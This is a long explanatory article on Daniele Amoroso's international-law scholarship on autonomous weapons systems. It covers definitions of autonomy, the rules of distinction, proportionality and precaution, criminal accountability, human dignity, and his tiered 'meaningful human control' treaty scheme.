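# Daniele Amoroso on international law and meaningful human control of autonomous weapons

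## Daniele Amoroso's work and the debate on autonomous weapons

Daniele Amoroso is an Italian scholar of international law at the University of Cagliari. Since 2017 he has written repeatedly on autonomous weapons systems, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. With Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher at the University of Naples Federico II, he argues that international law already obliges states to keep some human control over these weapons. The two have also drafted a scheme for a future treaty, under which the amount of control would depend on the weapon's mission, its surroundings and its technical abilities. The requirement is usually called "meaningful human control", meaning control over the use of force that is more than nominal. Governments and campaigners of very different views accept the phrase but disagree about what it requires.

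### Career and main writings

Amoroso took a doctorate in law and economics in 2011 and, according to his CV (Amoroso, 2024), became an associate professor at Cagliari in December 2017. He belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a body of experts that wants limits on robotic weapons and that the roboticist Noel Sharkey co-founded in 2009. The pre-2017 publications that ICRAC lists for him deal with other parts of international law, such as the reluctance of courts to rule on foreign affairs. He also works with the armed forces. According to a speaker's profile, Lexxion's *Daniele Amoroso*, the Italian defence minister appointed him in 2023 to the commission drafting Italy's manual of international law for military operations, and he co-wrote the report of a NATO working group on human control of AI-based systems.

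Amoroso's work on weapons began with two articles in 2017. In *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2017) tried to combine arguments for a ban based on duties and rights with arguments based on the consequences for peace. Their "confluence model" puts duties and rights first and uses consequences to decide cases where no duty or right applies. It rules out autonomy in lethal weapons but allows full autonomy in some defensive systems that fire only at objects. In *Jus in bello and jus ad bellum arguments against autonomy*, Amoroso (2017) reassessed the arguments based on the law on how wars are fought and the law on when states may resort to force.

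The next papers moved from whether to ban these weapons to how people should control them. In *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2018 report for Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation, Amoroso, Sauer and colleagues set out a five-level scale of human control and advised the German government on where to draw the line. The following August, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) turned the scale into a treaty proposal in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, a working paper for ICRAC. The proposed if-then rules assign a level of control to each use of a weapon, and a strict default applies where states have agreed no rule.

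Amoroso (2020) made the legal argument at book length in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Law*, adding human rights law, criminal responsibility, state responsibility and human dignity. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2020) surveyed the debate for roboticists and compared the rival policies on control. Their 2021 article in *Ethics & International Affairs* is the fullest statement of their joint scheme and compares it with a proposal the International Committee of the Red Cross published that year.

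Since then, he has extended his work beyond weapons. He co-edited a 2024 research handbook whose opening chapter, *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024), applies the concept to automated vehicles, medical and care robots, and decision-support software. He returned to weapons with a restatement of existing law and a review of the treaty proposals, available in English as *The legality of autonomous weapons systems under international humanitarian law* (Amoroso, 2025) and in Italian as *La disciplina dei sistemi d'arma autonomi nel diritto internazionale umanitario* (Amoroso, 2025). The latest addition, *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026), concerns AI systems that only recommend targets to a person who formally decides.

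### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Amoroso and Tamburrini found two official definitions of autonomy in use, and whether autonomous weapons exist depends on which one is used. The British Ministry of Defence, in 2011 doctrine that it repeated in 2017, required an autonomous system to be "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction" and to choose its actions based on that understanding. No existing weapon understands anything in the ordinary sense, and Amoroso and Tamburrini saw no basis for estimating when one might. The British definition therefore placed the legal problem in an indefinite future. In 2016 British diplomats told other states that autonomous weapons "do not, and may never, exist".

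The two also rejected the ministry's distinction between autonomous weapons and merely "automated" ones. According to the ministry, an automated weapon follows programmed rules, so anyone who knows the rules can foresee what it will do. But engineers who use machine learning do not write such rules. Even when engineers do write the rules, the weapon's behaviour depends on what it encounters, and a programmer cannot foresee everything that will turn up in a city street.

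Britain has since abandoned the definition. In 2018 a House of Lords committee called it "out of step" with international usage. That July, in *Shifting definitions* (2018), the campaign group Article 36 reported the first signs of flexibility in a new ministry paper. A 2022 policy dropped the language about intent. According to Article 36's *New UK government position on autonomous weapons*, the government now treats as unacceptable any system that identifies, selects and attacks targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, Watts told a later Lords committee on AI in weapons that the ministry had also withdrawn the 2017 doctrine.

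No new definition replaced it. The later committee complained that the lack of one hampered British policy and diplomacy, and proposed definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons, which the UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* reprints. In 2024 the government declined to adopt an official definition, partly because it feared that one might help others build legal restrictions on weapons the government wants. Amoroso and Tamburrini's criticism therefore concerns a text no longer in force, but their worry about what it left out remains. In 2023, Forces News reported, a British minister told Parliament that the country "does not possess fully autonomous weapon systems", although there was no official definition against which to check the statement.

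The other definition comes from a 2012 US Department of Defense directive, revised in 2023, which counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The literature calls selecting and attacking targets the critical functions. The International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch use nearly the same words, so the leading military power shares a starting point with the campaigners who want these weapons banned. Under the same directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that the difference is who judges what is a target. The definition of an autonomous weapon does not require artificial intelligence, so arguably even a landmine meets it. Amoroso treats artificial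 intelligence only as a technology that makes greater autonomy possible.

Several weapons already in service meet the American test, and four of them recur in Amoroso's work:

- Iron Dome is an Israeli defence against short-range rockets. Its operators enter the area to protect; the system detects a launch, tracks the rocket and fires an interceptor only if that area is under threat. Operators can in principle veto the shot, but they have a split second to do so, and Amoroso and Tamburrini concluded that the system is autonomous in practice.
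- Harpy NG, also Israeli, is a loitering munition: a drone that circles over an assigned area for up to nine hours, searches for enemy radar signals and dives into their source.
- Brimstone is a British air-to-ground missile. In its laser-guided mode a person picks each target. In its fire-and-forget mode the crew load data on the kind of target and the area to search, and the missile finds and attacks armoured vehicles there by itself.
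- Super aEgis II is a stationary South Korean sentry gun for the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. It can identify, track and fire at intruders unaided, or it can wait for a human command. As far as is known, Amoroso writes, a person keeps the decision to fire.

Just Security reports that in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a newer loitering munition that can reportedly use AI to find and attack targets even where jamming has cut the radio link to its operator.

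### From defining autonomy to specifying control

The American test is too broad, which is the opposite fault to the British one. Iron Dome and Harpy NG both meet it. Governments have not challenged Iron Dome's autonomy in international forums, since it shoots at rockets. Harpy NG is more troubling because it may still be circling when civilians walk into its search area or when the enemy drives a radar up to a hospital. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore treat meeting the test as necessary, but not sufficient, for a weapon's autonomy to raise concern.

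The philosopher Robert Sparrow suggested a definition that might better pick out the troubling weapons. It would count only those so complex that, even when they work perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what they will attack and why. Amoroso and Tamburrini found the idea attractive but unusable without a measure of complexity, since complexity might refer to the hardware, the software or the battlefield. Harpy NG also fits the definition poorly, because it is a fairly simple machine but one of the most worrying.

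They gave up the search at that point and asked instead what control people should have over the critical functions of any weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini offer several reasons why states took up this question more readily than the call for a ban. Diplomats without technical training can understand human control, and the phrase is vague enough for opponents to negotiate over it. Delegates who would never agree on where automation ends and autonomy begins may also still agree on what a human operator must do. But the vagueness has moved from the word "autonomous" to the word "meaningful", as Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) acknowledge in the title of *Filling the Empty Box*.

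Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation named like the treaty provision on the legal review of weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in April 2013. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that an author named Adams had used it about robotic warfare about a decade earlier, but that use had little effect. Article 36 was responding to a contradiction in British policy. A minister had just promised the House of Lords that weapons "will always be under human control", but the ministry's 2011 doctrine described letting an unmanned aircraft fire using its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and as lawful if the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles.

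In *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36 replied that a bare promise of human control is not enough, since a human always sets some parameters of a machine's mission. The group listed minimum requirements for meaningful control over an attack. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why the system has proposed a given object as a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Abbink and colleagues trace this thinking to the case of a person who has no substantive control because they press "fire" whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation.

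Article 36 asked for meaningful human control over each individual attack. One attack might include several target objects, but control would be lost once a weapon carried out a series of attacks that each needed separate consideration. Others soon stopped specifying individual attacks. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a 2014 paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, found people using the phrase without saying whether they meant control over weapons, over their critical functions or over attacks. These are different demands, since a commander may have full control over whether to launch a Harpy NG but none over which radar it hits six hours later.

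States discuss autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. Experts met informally each year from 2014 to 2016. The member states then created a Group of Governmental Experts, whose first planned session, in August 2017, did not take place for lack of money. When Amoroso and Tamburrini reviewed the group's work in 2020, its main result was a set of eleven non-binding guiding principles. Under one of them, human responsibility for decisions to use lethal force "must be retained", but the states had not agreed on what a responsible human has to do.

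### The rules of attack and the weapons review

Amoroso looks for part of the answer in international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict and which states have already accepted. Its rules on attacks appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Amoroso builds on three of those rules and on one procedural duty.

Distinction means that armed forces may target only combatants and military objectives. The status of a person or thing can change within minutes. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. A school becomes a military objective if an army stores weapons in it. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight is no longer a lawful target.

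Proportionality applies when an attack on a lawful target may also harm civilians. It forbids the attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage" that the attacker anticipates. The commander has to estimate both and weigh them before the attack, so the law judges the decision by what the commander could expect at the time rather than by the outcome. The standard is that of a "reasonable military commander", which allows more than one lawful answer.

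Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to comply with the rules of distinction and proportionality. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. They must also keep enough control over the attack to cancel or suspend it if the target proves to be civilian or the harm excessive. The word "feasible" limits these duties to what is possible in practice.

The procedural duty is the weapons review under Article 36 of the Protocol, which requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty binds only parties to the Protocol, but the United States and Israel, which have not joined, also review their weapons. Because of the words "some or all", a reviewer may approve a weapon for use on the open sea but not in a city. Amoroso acknowledges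 that neither this article nor any other rule of humanitarian law mentions autonomous weapons. His claim about the law in force concerns what these general rules imply when a machine selects the target.

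## Why Amoroso holds that the law requires human control

Amoroso argues for human control on three grounds: the rules of attack, criminal responsibility and human dignity. He made the full case in his 2020 book and updated the part on humanitarian law in 2025. From each ground, he and Tamburrini derive a role for the human who shares control with a weapon. As a "fail-safe actor", the person stops a malfunctioning weapon before it causes unlawful harm. As an "accountability attractor", the person keeps enough control for a court to hold someone criminally responsible. As a "moral agency enactor", the person ensures that a moral agent, rather than a machine, makes decisions about life, bodily integrity and property.

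### Machines and the rules of attack

A weapons review traditionally asks whether a weapon is of a forbidden kind, such as a blinding laser. An autonomous weapon also does work that soldiers used to do, so Amoroso holds that the reviewer must ask whether it can follow the rules of distinction and proportionality, and in what surroundings. In the 2020 book, Amoroso turns this question into a "legality test" by describing abstract scenarios and asking whether deploying an autonomous weapon would be lawful if all the conditions of a scenario held. The test does not make autonomous weapons unlawful as a class. Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan, who reviewed the book in 2021, granted that abstract scenarios may oversimplify the subject but found them a helpful first orientation. She wanted more on civil wars and other conflicts that are not between states.

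On distinction, Amoroso moves from easy cases to hard ones. Weapons such as Harpy NG and Brimstone already handle the easy ones, because radars can be detected by their emissions and tanks are military by nature. Humanitarian law also helps by requiring fighters to distinguish themselves from civilians and giving medical services the red cross as an emblem, since sensors can detect such signs. A machine may even be able to recognise a soldier surrendering with raised hands. According to some reports, the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun, can do this, although it is stationed in a demilitarised zone, where there is little that could cause it to make a mistake.

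An attacker cannot always tell from appearance whether a person or building is a lawful target. A civilian who has joined the fighting may look just like a neighbour who has not, and a school full of ammunition still looks like a school. To tell the difference, an attacker has to understand what people are doing and what a building is used for. In 2025 Amoroso judged that AI still could not do this and saw no concrete evidence of an imminent breakthrough. He cited reports from 2024 and 2025 by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch, but no test results for any weapon. He allows that better training data and methods could change this.

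Assessing proportionality involves three steps. The attacker first estimates the civilian harm. Software already helps with this, particularly in the US military, which uses programs that calculate blast radii and damage to nearby buildings. The attacker then puts a value on the expected military advantage, which is harder because it depends on the phase of the war and the importance of the target. Finally, the attacker decides whether the harm would be excessive in relation to the advantage. This last step is the hardest to code because it weighs civilian lives against something as different as the tactical value of a military installation, and the "reasonable military commander" standard provides no formula for doing so.

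The American legal scholar Michael Schmitt suggested that commanders could program the weapon in advance with an acceptable level of civilian harm for each kind of target, such as a tank. Amoroso (2017), in *Jus in bello and jus ad bellum arguments against autonomy in weapons*, replied that an attack must stay proportionate until it ends, and the value of destroying a tank may change while the weapon is in the air. If people updated those levels in real time, the weapon would hardly be autonomous.

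Amoroso argues that, given these limits of machines, the duty of precaution requires attackers to include a human in the targeting decision if doing so is feasible and makes targeting more accurate. For the same reason, he holds that designers must build weapons that trained operators can control and limit. But nobody has to approve each Iron Dome shot during a rocket attack, because the delay would endanger lives.

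The argument depends on the premise that humans improve targeting. Amoroso thinks they do because people and machines make different errors. An AI system finds statistical patterns without understanding what they mean, so it can make errors that no person would make, and an enemy can cause such errors by manipulating its input. Amoroso and Tamburrini used to illustrate this with systems that mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Those experiments date from the 2010s and are weak evidence about current systems. The 2025 chapter drops them and cites research from that year on how human and machine errors in classifying images differ. Amoroso concludes that people and machines should make up for each other's weaknesses.

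In his reading of existing law, autonomous weapons are lawful only under these conditions:

- Where civilians and military targets are close together, as in cities, people take the critical decisions during planning, and a human commander remains responsible for them.
- The weapon may attack targets that nobody planned for only in settings such as deserts or the sea, where civilians are reliably absent or clearly separated from the targets.
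- In every setting, a person can block or interrupt the weapon to prevent harm to civilians. This is the fail-safe role.
- Operators have training that guards against automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's advice despite signs that it is wrong, and an interface that makes the machine's workings intelligible.

These 2025 conditions mention only civilians, but the ban on attacking soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight applies even where there are no civilians. Amoroso had pointed this out in 2017, and for that reason he considered lethal uses problematic everywhere.

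Others doubt that human involvement makes attacks more lawful. Early in the debate, the American roboticist Ronald Arkin suggested that robots might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, since they feel no fear or anger and can hold their fire for longer. But he also warned of "daunting problems" in getting machines to recognise targets. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that a machine that performed better than soldiers on average could still make a disastrous mistake that a person at the controls would have caught.

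Heller (2023), a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, argues that critics of autonomous weapons wrongly imagine a human soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly. Decades of psychological research show that bias, exhaustion and fear distort human decisions, above all in combat. Heller also denies that the law usually calls for deep understanding. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) points out that most of the law's categories depend on visible things such as a uniform or a white flag, although he accepts that judging whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting sometimes needs a human.

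Heller and Amoroso are closer than this suggests on where such weapons could be lawful. Heller would allow an autonomous weapon only in situations where it complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would, and the state using it would have to show this. He expects machines to meet this standard in the air and at sea fairly soon, but thinks that in close fighting in dense cities it may take decades, or never happen. Once a machine meets the standard, Heller would take humans out of the decision, whereas Amoroso requires a person who can intervene in every setting. The duty of precaution alone does not support Amoroso here. It calls for human involvement because that improves targeting, so if interventions began to make the results worse, the same duty would count against them.

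In a 2025 reply to Heller, *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, the international lawyer Marta Bo disputes the comparison between humans and autonomous weapons. She notes that states have not agreed on a tolerable error rate and that good statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. A machine's accuracy on test data may also be a poor guide to its accuracy on a new battlefield. Armies also mostly combine people and AI, so an error often has several linked causes. Heller answers that psychologists have studied how people decide under stress and that armies know how accurately soldiers shoot. But shooting accuracy does not measure how often soldiers choose the wrong target, and neither scholar cites a trial that compares soldiers and autonomous weapons in the same task. For now, much depends on who bears the burden of proof, and Heller's own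 rule places it on the state that wants the weapon.

A post on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy blog, which grew out of a 2018 roundtable and does not represent the ICRC's position, rejects the contrast between human and machine decisions. It argues that people exercise control when a weapon follows the software they wrote. It sees the real choice as one between a person deciding during the attack and people defining a procedure beforehand. The post takes meaningful human control to mean whatever human or technical measures keep an operation within the law and the commander's intent. This would sometimes require close human involvement, but in other cases nobody would need to be able to intervene.

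Amoroso and Tamburrini's doubts about prediction matter here because an instruction gives control only over situations that its writer foresaw. The discussion under the post accepts that developers would have to limit what a learning weapon could learn and check those limits beforehand. It leaves open whether they would have to anticipate every change in the weapon's behaviour. If testing could rule out unlawful behaviour in advance, the case for a human fail-safe would be much weaker.

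### Who answers for an unlawful strike

Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to find and attack armoured vehicles on the edge of a town, and it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and kills the passengers. A soldier who knowingly fired on the bus would have committed a war crime. A court cannot try the munition, so prosecutors have to look for a person to charge. Amoroso lists many candidates, including the commander, the operators, the programmer, the manufacturer, the official who bought the weapon and the lawyer who reviewed it.

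In their defence, the programmer can say that nobody could anticipate every street, the reviewer that nobody could test for every street, and the commander that the weapon had worked until then. Ethicists call this the problem of many hands, where a group produces the result but no member is individually to blame.

A person who programs a weapon to kill civilians is clearly guilty, and so is a commander who uses it in a setting it was not designed for and where war crimes are likely to result. In other cases, the difficulty is the mental element, the state of mind that makes harmful conduct a crime. The statute of the International Criminal Court requires intent and knowledge unless it provides otherwise. In the example, nobody intended to hit a bus or knew that the munition would. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that learning algorithms,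 misread sensor data and malfunctions still make intent, knowledge or recklessness hard to show. Seixas-Nunes (2022), in *Accountability and Liability for the Deployment of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, separates hardware malfunctions and accidents due to human fault from software errors. The bus strike is a software error, the category in which a guilty individual is hardest to find.

The commander may instead have thought that the munition might well hit civilians and sent it anyway. Lawyers call this acceptance of a foreseen risk *dolus eventualis*. In the 2020 book, Amoroso treats it as a likely scenario with autonomous weapons but holds that the court cannot punish it. The court wavered on this, notably in the Lubanga case, but has since ruled out liability on that basis, and Amoroso agrees with this reading of its statute. Hoffberger-Pippan found his arguments convincing but noted that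 the question remains controversial.

Amoroso also considers several ways to close the gap. Commanders are responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. But a commander could not have foreseen an unpredictable error, and the munition acts too fast for anyone to stop it. One proposal would punish people who knew that their conduct was risky, even if they did not know exactly why. In his view, this comes close to punishing people without fault and could make a scapegoat of whoever was closest to the incident. It would also require changing international criminal law, and states would resist that change as much as a ban on autonomous weapons.

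Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that making the state pay for all civilian damage its autonomous weapons cause, as others propose, could not replace criminal responsibility, because state responsibility mainly repairs harm, while criminal law punishes and condemns. They cite the Nuremberg tribunal, which held that international crimes "are committed by men, not by abstract entities". It is also uncertain whether the state would be liable under present law. The general rules on state responsibility require no guilty mind, but they only govern what follows from a breach. According to the book, the particular rule the state may have broken can itself require a mental element.

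The philosopher Susanne Burri sees no responsibility gap if commanders are careful. A conscientious commander deploys the weapon only where it can recognise the conditions that make killing permissible, and one who deploys it elsewhere is to blame for the harm. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich defines control more precisely. A commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not occur in them without that order. The outcome may be a probability, so control does not require certainty about every shot.

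Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that the commander must then know with high confidence that the real battlefield is like the imagined one. That is plausible in an empty desert, but on the edge of a town traffic changes by the minute, and the commander could not be sure that the munition would meet only armoured vehicles. The reply therefore limits Burri and Himmelreich's answer to simple settings, where a careful decision to deploy may be enough to hold the commander responsible. Elsewhere a person must keep control for longer, which is the reason for the accountability attractor.

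Heller, whose argument Bo sets out, objects that soldiers already cause deaths for which nobody is guilty. A soldier who fires on a vehicle, honestly believing it is an enemy tank, commits no war crime, and neither does an operator whose normally reliable missile goes astray. Heller thinks this gap should trouble us only if autonomous weapons would widen it, and he expects them to misidentify fewer targets. This is a strong reply to anyone who treats impunity as a new problem. But when a soldier fires on a bus, a court can examine what the soldier saw and believed, whereas when the munition hits one, the court can examine only earlier decisions by people who never saw the bus.

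Bo accepts that the gap already exists but not that it is inevitable. She argues that armies call a strike a mistake when it may result from failures throughout the targeting process. She expects criminal law to focus more on failures to supervise and on risks that a person could have foreseen. The law would then cover much of what Amoroso thinks the International Criminal Court cannot prosecute, but for now this is a proposal about how the law should develop. When she wrote, no court had tried anyone for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon.

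Bo also describes a danger for the person who serves as Amoroso and Tamburrini's "accountability attractor". As aircraft became more automated, investigators kept blaming pilots for failures of systems that the pilots no longer fully controlled. A person who supervises a weapon without the time or information to stop it could likewise be blamed for its errors. That role therefore makes sense only if the person has real control.

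### Human dignity and the Martens Clause

The argument from dignity has the weakest basis in existing law. Campaigners for a ban rely partly on the Martens Clause, first adopted in 1899, which keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Schmitt objects that weapons law now has plenty of specific rules, so the clause no longer has a role. Amoroso answers that the International Court of Justice rejected a similar Russian argument in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons and stressed the clause's value for dealing with new military technology. Yet he concluded in 2017 that the clause can only reinforce other arguments and cannot outlaw autonomous weapons by itself, because states never meant it to be a separate source of law.

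The appeal to humanity takes two forms. One is that killing is arbitrary unless it follows from human judgement, because only a human can appreciate the value of the life at stake. Christof Heyns, then a United Nations expert on unlawful killings, proposed the other, that a person facing a machine has no one to ask for mercy, however slim the chance of receiving it. The lawyer Marco Sassòli replied that a targeting decision need only meet the law's objective requirements, whoever or whatever makes it. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubted that the possibility of mercy helps a victim who does not receive it.

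Amoroso thought these objections partly succeeded, because no one can deduce from the word "dignity" that machines must not kill. But he argued that what counts as undignified depends partly on what people at a given time find intolerable, and he cited statements by states, parliamentary resolutions and opinion polls as signs of growing hostility to autonomous weapons. He wrote that this was evidence of a trend, and that drawing a final conclusion from it would be speculative.

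With Tamburrini, Amoroso has defended a more philosophical version of the argument. Burri had compared the robot to a lion, which shows its prey no disrespect by killing it. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that this comparison reduces the choice to kill or spare someone to a check on whether the person is a lawful target. They follow Sparrow, who argues that even in war a decision to kill must acknowledge the other as a person, and that with an autonomous weapon nobody decides whether the target lives. The moral agency enactor would make that decision. Their reply will persuade only readers who already believe that killing a lawful target requires a further moral decision, which Sassòli denies.

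Heller finds it ethically problematic to reject a weapon for lacking compassion if it would kill fewer civilians. The dignity argument does not depend on whether humans or machines make fewer mistakes. But anyone who holds it must be prepared to accept some additional deaths if machines become more accurate than humans. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shereshevsky and Shany (2025) likewise oppose autonomous weapons on grounds they consider relevant whether or not machines outperform humans.

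Amoroso's view of what dignity requires in law has varied. In the 2020 book, he treats dignity as arguably a legal norm that guides how other rules are interpreted, and concludes that humans must keep agency over targeting decisions, to a degree that depends on the circumstances. He draws on Kant's principle that no one may treat a person as a mere object, which Germany's Constitutional Court applied in 2006. In the 2025 chapter, he does not base the duties he finds in humanitarian law on dignity. He lists a ban on weapons that target people among the rules a new treaty could add on the basis of shared ethical concerns.

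## How much human control each weapon needs

Amoroso and Tamburrini derive human roles from law and ethics, but these roles do not specify who must do what before a particular weapon fires. Many proposals set one standard for all weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini call these "uniform" policies and think none of them works. Between 2019 and 2021, they developed their treaty scheme as an alternative.

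### One standard for every weapon

The most permissive standard comes from *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), a report by the AIV and CAVV, which advise the Dutch government on foreign affairs and international law. It distinguishes a narrow "loop" of decisions from a wider one. The narrow loop covers selecting and attacking a specific target, which a weapon may do alone. The wider loop is the whole targeting process, in which people set objectives, choose weapons and consider the effects on civilians. On this view, the commander who activates an autonomous weapon makes the real decision to use force. The weapon itself decides nothing, because it only applies human rules to signals from its sensors.

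For the Dutch advisers, control is meaningful if people consciously decide to use the weapon and know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to judge whether the attack will be lawful. The weapon must also have passed realistic tests, and its users need proper training. The advisers saw no need for new law. The Dutch government likewise placed human control in the wider loop, telling parliament that autonomous weapons are under meaningful control if armed forces use them responsibly. It rejected only "fully autonomous" weapons, which lack such control.

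Amoroso and Tamburrini call this policy "boxed autonomy", because the commander confines the weapon to a box defined by target type, time and place. They accept that it suits many planned attacks, where people know the targets and their locations in advance. It does not suit targets of opportunity, because nobody can judge beforehand whether it is lawful to attack a target they do not yet know about. Even a planned attack can become unlawful if civilians enter the box after launch. The state still owes those civilians a duty of care, but nobody acting for it can influence what happens.

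The Dutch advisers partly anticipated this when they wrote that control weakens as a weapon travels for longer through changing surroundings, and ends once people can no longer predict its behaviour. But they relied on commanders to judge the risk before launch, whereas Amoroso and Tamburrini want someone to be able to act afterwards. The rule of precautions supports Amoroso and Tamburrini's position. The ICRC argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that advance instructions are not enough, because the duty to cancel an unlawful attack, where feasible, continues after launch. The Dutch advisers have also changed their recommendations. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (AIV/CAVV, 2021), they urged the Netherlands to support a ban on fully autonomous weapons and regulation of semi-autonomous ones.

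At the other extreme, some would allow no autonomy in the critical functions. Wood (2026), a critic of this view at Hamburg University of Technology, quotes Human Rights Watch's demand that people control "individual attacks, not simply overall operations", and its claim that only a ban can guarantee this. Amoroso and Tamburrini grant that such a policy would secure all three human roles, but object that it would also outlaw air defences that armed forces have long used with little controversy. These systems repeat a few set actions against incoming projectiles, usually from a fixed base and with very little risk to civilians.

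Supervision is the middle position, in which the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The 2012 US directive allowed this for defending staffed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that the weapon did not select people as targets. GroenLinks, a Dutch green party, wanted supervision to be the minimum for all weapons, so it called for a ban on autonomous weapons, which the Dutch define as weapons that nobody can stop after launch.

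Amoroso and Tamburrini agree that supervision suits missile defence. They argue that making supervision the general standard would let states build ever faster offensive weapons whose supervisors could only watch. They add that automation bias gets worse when a person's only power is to override a choice the machine has already made, and cite a 1999 paper by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick.

### Levels, properties and bridge rules

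Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude that policy on human control should be "differentiated", so that the level of control depends on how a weapon is used. American diplomats in Geneva had also rejected any "one-size-fits-all level of human judgment". But a flexible policy might not bind states, which might then only exchange good practices and review their own weapons. The proposed policy is therefore also "prudential", meaning that strict control applies unless states have agreed that less is enough.

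The scale has five levels, which Amoroso and Tamburrini adapted from Noel Sharkey with small changes to the last two. Lower numbers mean more human control.

| Level | What the program does | What the person does | Matching uniform policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Does not choose targets | Selects the target and starts the attack | No autonomy |
| L2 | Suggests several targets | Chooses which of them to attack | No autonomy |
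| L3 | Selects the target | Must approve it before the attack | None |
| L4 | Selects and attacks the target | Supervises and can abort the attack | Supervision |
| L5 | Selects and attacks targets within the mission's goals | Has no further part after activation | Dutch wider loop |

Three sets of properties determine which level a use requires:

- "What" properties describe the mission. It may be defensive or offensive, and its targets may be planned or targets of opportunity. It also matters whether the targets are people, vehicles and buildings with people in them, or empty objects.
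- "Where" properties describe the surroundings, including how quickly they change, whether civilians or friendly forces are present, and whether the enemy has autonomous systems there.
- "How" properties are the technical abilities that affect how well people can predict and control the weapon, such as learning, loitering and moving in a swarm.

A bridge rule is an if-then sentence that connects these properties to a level of human control. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects and its surroundings are sufficiently structured (orderly and predictable), then a person must supervise it and be able to override it (L4).

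The default is L1 or L2. It covers every weapon and every use for which states have not agreed a bridge rule. The 2021 version of the scheme gives states five guidelines for writing exceptions:

1. L4 is acceptable only for weapons that do nothing but defend against objects.
2. L3 is acceptable for planned targets. People have already chosen them, so the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed that would make the attack unlawful.
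3. L3 may also be acceptable against people, or objects with people in them, in fully structured places without civilians, such as the high seas or deserts. The operator can then check whether anyone has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight.
4. Loitering, learning and swarming count in favour of L1 or L2.
5. L5 is not meaningful human control, unless the limits on time and space are so tight that the choice of target is reliably traceable to a person.

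The L3 exceptions also have a practical purpose. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that some missions have too weak a data link for a person to choose each target, and approving a target takes less bandwidth. L3 still needs a link, though, so if jamming cuts it completely, the weapon must either not fire or operate at L5.

Control also depends on what the operator knows. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require designers to make weapons "interpretable", so that operators can understand the information the machine is processing, and "explainable", so that operators can get the reasons for a choice of target in terms they understand. Operators would also need training in the weapon's limits and in resisting automation bias. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite as a warning the American Patriot air-defence missile, which has shot down friendly aircraft.

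These duties could rule out more weapons than the levels do. In 2019 Amoroso and Tamburrini judged that deep neural networks, the technology behind most recent AI, mostly could not meet the two design requirements, and concluded that weapons failing them are incompatible with meaningful human control. Taken literally, this conclusion would exclude many AI systems even at L2. Missile defences act too fast for anyone to read an explanation, so Amoroso and Tamburrini considered a special arrangement for them, such as a display that colours incoming objects by how closely they resemble known projectiles.

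### Four weapons on the scale

Iron Dome is the clearest case for L4, since it fires only at rockets and defends a fixed area. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that having a person choose or approve every shot would be a serious security risk. But the operator has only a split second to veto a shot, and they call this kind of supervision an illusion in offensive weapons. The AIV/CAVV pointed out that people supervising such defences may be too late to prevent a wrong shot but can then shut the system down. The exception for Iron Dome therefore depends more on the low risk to civilians than on the quality of human control.

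Super aEgis II, the South Korean sentry gun, also guards a fixed and structured place, but its targets are people. Amoroso and Tamburrini assign it to L3. The gun may find and track an intruder, but a person must check for signs of surrender before approving the shot. In 2019, they allowed L4 for any weapon with "exclusively defensive functions", which could describe a sentry gun. Later versions of the scheme require that the weapon defend only against objects, perhaps because of cases like this. A person who only approves or rejects the machine's choices, as at L3, is also prone to automation bias.

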